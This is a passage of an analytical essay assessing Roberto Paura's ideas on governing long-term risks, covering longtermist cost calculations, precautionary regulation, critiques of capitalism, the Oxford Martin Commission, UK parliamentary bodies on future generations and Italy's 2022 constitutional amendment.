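The critics' more practical charge is that distant risks take money and effort from present ones. Umbau cites a calculation by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, who assume 10²⁴ future lives and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending on AI safety would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe this century by 1%. They conclude that every $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives, far more than bednets against malaria could do. (The essay gives their assumed chance of catastrophe as 0.001%, but the sum works only with 0.1%.)

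If we leave future people out of this sum, a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and cutting that chance by 1% saves 80,000 lives for the $1 billion. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that about $5,000 spent on bednets saves a life, so the same money would save 200,000 people if spent on bednets. But if the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is 1 in 10, the AI spending saves eight million people now alive, far more than bednets would. The choice can therefore depend on the probability of disaster even if future people are not counted, and Paura declines to estimate that probability. Karpf would say that nobody can estimate it. In *Book Review*, he considers longtermists' probabilities "completely made up", and if he is right, neither result deserves much trust.

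Present problems and future risks compete for donations to some extent, because a donor can spend the same money only once. The competition need not be total, since effective altruists pay for bednets as well as AI research, and some people who give to AI safety might never have given to malaria prevention. Paura offers no evidence on how much the two compete, and only adds his proviso that present problems must not suffer.

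Longtermists would welcome most of this. MacAskill writes of the "tyranny of the present over the future" and compares concern for future people, who cannot vote or lobby, with the campaigns for women's suffrage and civil rights. They would object to the proviso. If it forbids moving any money from present needs to future ones, it rules out much of the climate policy Paura wants, since people today pay for emissions cuts whose main benefits come later. MacAskill could agree with a looser reading, that nobody should neglect the present. The real disagreement would be over how much people alive today should sacrifice, and Paura has not said.

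## How does Paura think long-term risks should be governed?

Paura has no worked-out plan for governing long-term risks. He reports Rees's call for tighter control of science, and he praises a few institutions that try to represent future generations. He argues at greater length that ordinary people should help choose what technology is for. These ideas first appear together in the 2019 review of books by Rees, Frase, and Bonneuil and Fressoz.

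### Rees's remedies

Paura reports that Rees worries about climate change, nuclear war, demographic change and the loss of biodiversity. New technology could add eugenics, biological terrorism, mass unemployment and a superintelligence that ends human life. Rees also fears that experiments in fields nobody can yet imagine might run out of control and endanger the world.

Paura reports that Rees wants a revised precautionary principle and solid regulation to stop research from moving too fast. Rees expects that without them, reckless scientists will produce another Manhattan Project. He adds that foreseeing and avoiding risks is an essential part of intelligence, so society as a whole must get better at looking ahead.

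In its usual form, the precautionary principle lets governments restrict an activity that may cause serious harm before scientists have proved that it does. Paura doesn't say how Rees would revise it. The principle is hardest to apply to experiments with a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. A 1 in 100 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 expected deaths, and few ethics committees would approve a physics experiment expected to kill 80 bystanders. But banning everything with a conceivable chance of catastrophe would stop much useful science, including some research on vaccines that might prevent one. A workable rule has to state how much evidence of safety is enough and who judges it.

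### Warnings without effect

Paura thinks Bonneuil and Fressoz share Rees's basic thesis that science alone is not enough. Yet their history casts doubt on Rees's remedy of better foresight, which would help if people had failed to act because they couldn't see far enough ahead. Bonneuil and Fressoz argue that people saw the dangers, but that others contained and silenced both the scientific warnings and the social protests.

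Besides Babbage's remark of 1832, Paura mentions an official inquiry in 1819 into the toxic discharges of steam engines, and several nineteenth-century studies raising concerns about coal running out. Economists later came to think of growth as free from natural limits. According to Paura, John Maynard Keynes helped bring about this change after the slump of the 1930s by treating the economy as a matter of keeping money circulating, so that exhausted coal mines would not matter.

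Paura overstates the case when he concludes that "we knew perfectly well what we were doing". Babbage was writing in 1832 about gases harmful to animals. Nobody could have known about global warming then, because experiments didn't show that carbon dioxide traps heat until the 1850s. The argument is much stronger for the decades since the 1970s.

Bonneuil and Fressoz also say that technical standards helped make unsustainable industry seem normal. Once officials had set a permitted level of pollution, people who objected to it had a much weaker case. This matters to anyone who wants solid regulation of AI or biotechnology, since an industry may welcome a weak safety standard that makes its products look respectable. Paura approvingly quotes Bonneuil and Fressoz, who put some of their hope in struggles outside science and government, but he doesn't explain how Rees's regulators would avoid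 repeating this history.

### Frase's four futures

Frase starts from two anxieties, that machines will take people's jobs and that ecological damage will leave too little to go round. He assumes that automation happens in any case. Combining the economic and political possibilities gives these outcomes:

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism: machines do the work and everyone shares the product. People still compete for status, but it no longer depends on income. | Rentism: goods cost almost nothing to copy, but the owners of patents and designs charge for their use. |
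| **Scarcity** | Socialism: communities of equals repair and recycle what earlier generations wasted. | Exterminism: the rich withdraw to safety and let the others die, or kill them. |

Frase takes his illustrations from science fiction. The replicators in *Star Trek*, which produce food, clothes or medicine for free, would support either communism or rentism, depending on who owned the designs. Paura mentions the film *Elysium*, where the rich live in orbit, as an example of exterminism. Workers replaced by machines become as superfluous as horses did after the car arrived.

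Frase acknowledges that these types are simplified. They are useful for governance because they separate what a technology can do from who benefits. But the scheme leaves out unaligned AI, because Frase's machines always serve someone. A superintelligence that escaped control could kill the owners in their fortresses along with everyone else, whether the society was equal or hierarchical.

### How much capitalism explains

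Paura blames "turbo-capitalism" for the existential risks of technology, and there is a reasonable argument for this view. A company that releases a dangerous product early keeps the profits while everybody shares the risk, and if it waits, it may lose its market to a less careful rival. This argument fits the oil industry and the private companies now competing to build more powerful AI.

Capitalism is a poor explanation for the Manhattan Project, although the review uses the project as an example of reckless science. The American government ran it in secret because it feared a German bomb, and there was no market demand for one. The Soviet Union, which had abolished private industry, built a nuclear arsenal and a huge secret biological weapons programme. It also dried up much of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. Rivalry between states explains the weapons better than capitalism does, and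 that rivalry could easily outlast capitalism.

The dates don't fit well either. "Turbo-capitalism" usually means the deregulated world economy that developed from about 1980, whereas Bonneuil and Fressoz begin with steam engines, and the first nuclear weapons date from 1945. Paura notes that many writers, including Bonneuil and Fressoz, prefer the word "Capitalocene" to "Anthropocene", so he could answer that he means capitalism in general, but that would account for only the steam engines and not nuclear weapons.

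A wrong diagnosis would lead to the wrong remedy, because taxes, liability and safety rules can change what companies do, but a government can exempt its own military laboratories from them. To restrain those laboratories, states need agreements with one another and ways to verify compliance, but Paura proposes neither in his review.

### A commission, a parliament and a constitution

In the 2023 essay on Musk, Paura praises the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations. Pascal Lamy, the former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired the commission, and its members included the economist Amartya Sen and Michelle Bachelet, the former president of Chile.

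The commission's 2013 report, *Now for the Long Term*, came out of a year of research and debate among 19 members, one of whom was Rees. At its launch, according to the Oxford Martin School, Lamy remarked that "what's missing is not the knowledge, it's the action", which is close to what Bonneuil and Fressoz concluded from the history of pollution. The main recommendations were:

- a coalition of G20 countries, 30 companies and 40 cities to act on climate change, with measurable targets;
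- a voluntary exchange through which countries would share tax information and tackle tax avoidance;
- "sunset clauses" for publicly funded international bodies, so that governments would regularly review what they had achieved;
- CyberEx, an early warning platform for cyber threats;
- an end to harmful subsidies for fossil fuels and agriculture, with the money going to the poor;
- a network of "Fit Cities" to reduce chronic disease.

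None of these deals directly with human extinction or AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists five broader principles in the report, including "revaluing the future" by changing the incentives inside institutions. The discount rate officials use to compare costs over time is one such incentive. At 3% a year, damage of £1 million a century from now counts as only about £52,000 today, and at 1% it counts as about £370,000. Changing the rate can therefore decide whether a flood barrier or a nuclear waste store seems worth building.

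The commission couldn't make anyone adopt its ideas. A year later, the Oxford Martin School's *Taking action now, for the long term* (2014) reported that people had accessed the document well over a million times and that it had featured at 34 events. The school was pursuing four proposals, all still at the stage of meetings, working groups and talks. For example, it was discussing Fit Cities with the Mayor of London's office and looking for countries that might join the climate coalition.

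Paura also credits Rees with trying to set up a parliamentary committee on future generations in Britain. He probably means the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which Cambridge students created in October 2017. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2018), which hosted the group's secretariat, listed Rees among the 17 MPs and peers who had joined the group alongside its chair, the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner. At the launch, Rees regretted the short-termism of British policy and named biology, cyber attacks and AI as the sources of technological risk (Hanton, 2018, *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations*).

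"Committee" overstates this group's powers. All-party groups are informal, and they can hold meetings and publish reports but can't summon a minister or oblige the government to reply. In the research behind the group, *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2018) recommended starting with an all-party group and creating a formal select committee in the longer term. They also recommended a law requiring the government to describe each bill's long-term risks in its explanatory note.

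Rees later served on a committee with more standing, which the House of Lords appointed in October 2020 to examine how the country assesses and plans for "disruptive national hazards". Its report was the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). A minister later said that Rees had "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" the report, according to the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). Such a committee can gather evidence and expect an answer from the government, but it can't make ministers do what it recommends. The House of Lords notes that this one ceased to exist on the day it published its report. Ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the report in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). Rees was still complaining in January 2023 that the country was in denial about new "mega-threats",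 according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023).

A bill from another peer, Lord Bird, would have gone further. The UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022) would have required public bodies to publish assessments of how their decisions affect future generations, and set up a joint committee of Parliament on the subject. It passed the Lords and reached the Commons in February 2022 but never became law.

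Italy did amend its constitution that month, and Paura cites the change as proof that justice between generations has become a central ethical question. Article 9 now commits the Republic to protecting the environment, biodiversity and ecosystems, "also in the interest of future generations". Under the amended Article 41, private business is free but must not harm health, the environment, safety, liberty or human dignity (De Leonardis, 2022). Tripodina (2023) explains in *La tutela dell'ambiente nella Costituzione italiana* that environmental protection was not wholly new to the constitution, but the reform made it a fundamental principle.

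This has legal force that a commission's report lacks, because Italy's Constitutional Court can strike down a statute that conflicts with the constitution. But the court has to wait for a case, and people not yet born can't bring one. The court can also annul a bad law far more easily than it can make parliament pass a good one. Three years after the reform, *Il clima in Costituzione* (2025), a paper by the Italian climate think tank ECCO, still had a chapter proposing new governance instruments.

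The clause is also narrower than Paura's description of an amendment protecting "the interest of future generations". It mentions those generations only in connection with nature, so it offers little help against an engineered pandemic or an unaligned AI. Article 41 would be a better basis for restricting dangerous AI, since a law could appeal to safety, liberty and dignity. But those words were in the article long before 2022, and they restrain private business rather than the armed forces.

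### Daring to want another future

Paura's own programme focuses more on imagination than on law. According to the description of *Occupare il futuro*, he wants people to recover the capacity to aspire to a future radically different from the present. He had worked out the idea in *Sperare o aspirare?*, an article on futures studies and Christian theology in *The Future as a Problem* (Habdankaitė and Sisto, 2020), a special issue of a philosophy journal.

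Paura argues that Christian theology has mostly treated the future as closed, because God knows what will happen even though people don't. Futures studies treats it as open, because what happens depends partly on what people do. Paura discusses the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina's attempt at a middle way. Molina held that God knows what each person would freely choose in any circumstances and brings about the circumstances they actually face. For example, if a tree has fallen across a path, a walker is free to climb over it, but God already knew that he would turn back. Paura finds this convoluted and wonders how free the walker is.

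Paura has more sympathy for the Protestant theologian Jürgen Moltmann, who distinguished the future that grows out of the present (*futurum*) from the future that arrives as something new (*adventus*). Moltmann objected that forecasters who extend present trends serve those who already hold power, while people who have nothing ask for a different future. Paura sees a parallel with the sociologist Roberto Poli, who wants futures studies to replace prediction with "anticipation", which means looking for breaks with the past and letting people's hopes guide what they do now.

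Paura takes the political side of his argument from the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, who contrasts an "ethics of probability", based on counting, accounting and bets on disaster, with an "ethics of possibility", which takes seriously what poor and powerless groups aspire to. Paura clearly prefers the second, but governing risk requires the first as well. A ministry dividing its budget between pandemic defences and asteroid tracking needs estimates of how likely each disaster is, which it can't get from people's hopes. Paura relied on such estimates himself when he used Ord's odds to defend longtermists. Aspirations can help to settle what people most want to protect, but Paura doesn't say what should happen when groups want incompatible futures.

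In a later editorial for *Futuri*, Paura warns his own profession against "using" the future as a resource for the present, and urges it to "dare" the future instead. He complains that forecasters now rarely look more than ten years ahead because companies answer to their shareholders, whereas the Club of Rome's 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* projected trends to 2100. His complaint is fair for climate change or nuclear waste, but it matters less for AI, because if developers build a superintelligence by the mid-2030s, even a ten-year plan should account for it.

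Discussing the "colonisation" of the future by Big Tech with iGuzzini in 2023, Paura said that people should choose the goals of technology and use it for "real human emancipation", and that these aims differ significantly from those of the big companies. This "colonisation" was also a theme of his talk with the biologist Danilo Zagaria at the Scienza e Virgola festival in Trieste, which SISSA announced as a conversation about present generations' inability to think about tomorrow.

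This is only the beginning of an AI policy. Paura doesn't say which systems need a licence, what tests they should pass or who pays when one does harm. He also doesn't say how to reduce the companies' power. Breaking them up might leave more developers racing one another, and they might be harder to inspect. His institute's methods could support a more definite policy. For instance, a government might ask a citizens' assembly to compare scenarios for advanced AI and require parliament to vote on the assembly's recommendations.

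A vote would settle only what people want from AI and would not make an unaligned system obey. Someone would have to test AI systems before release and have the authority to stop any that failed. Paura came closest to this in 2019, when he reported Rees's idea of "solid regulation" of research, but he did not say who the regulator should be.
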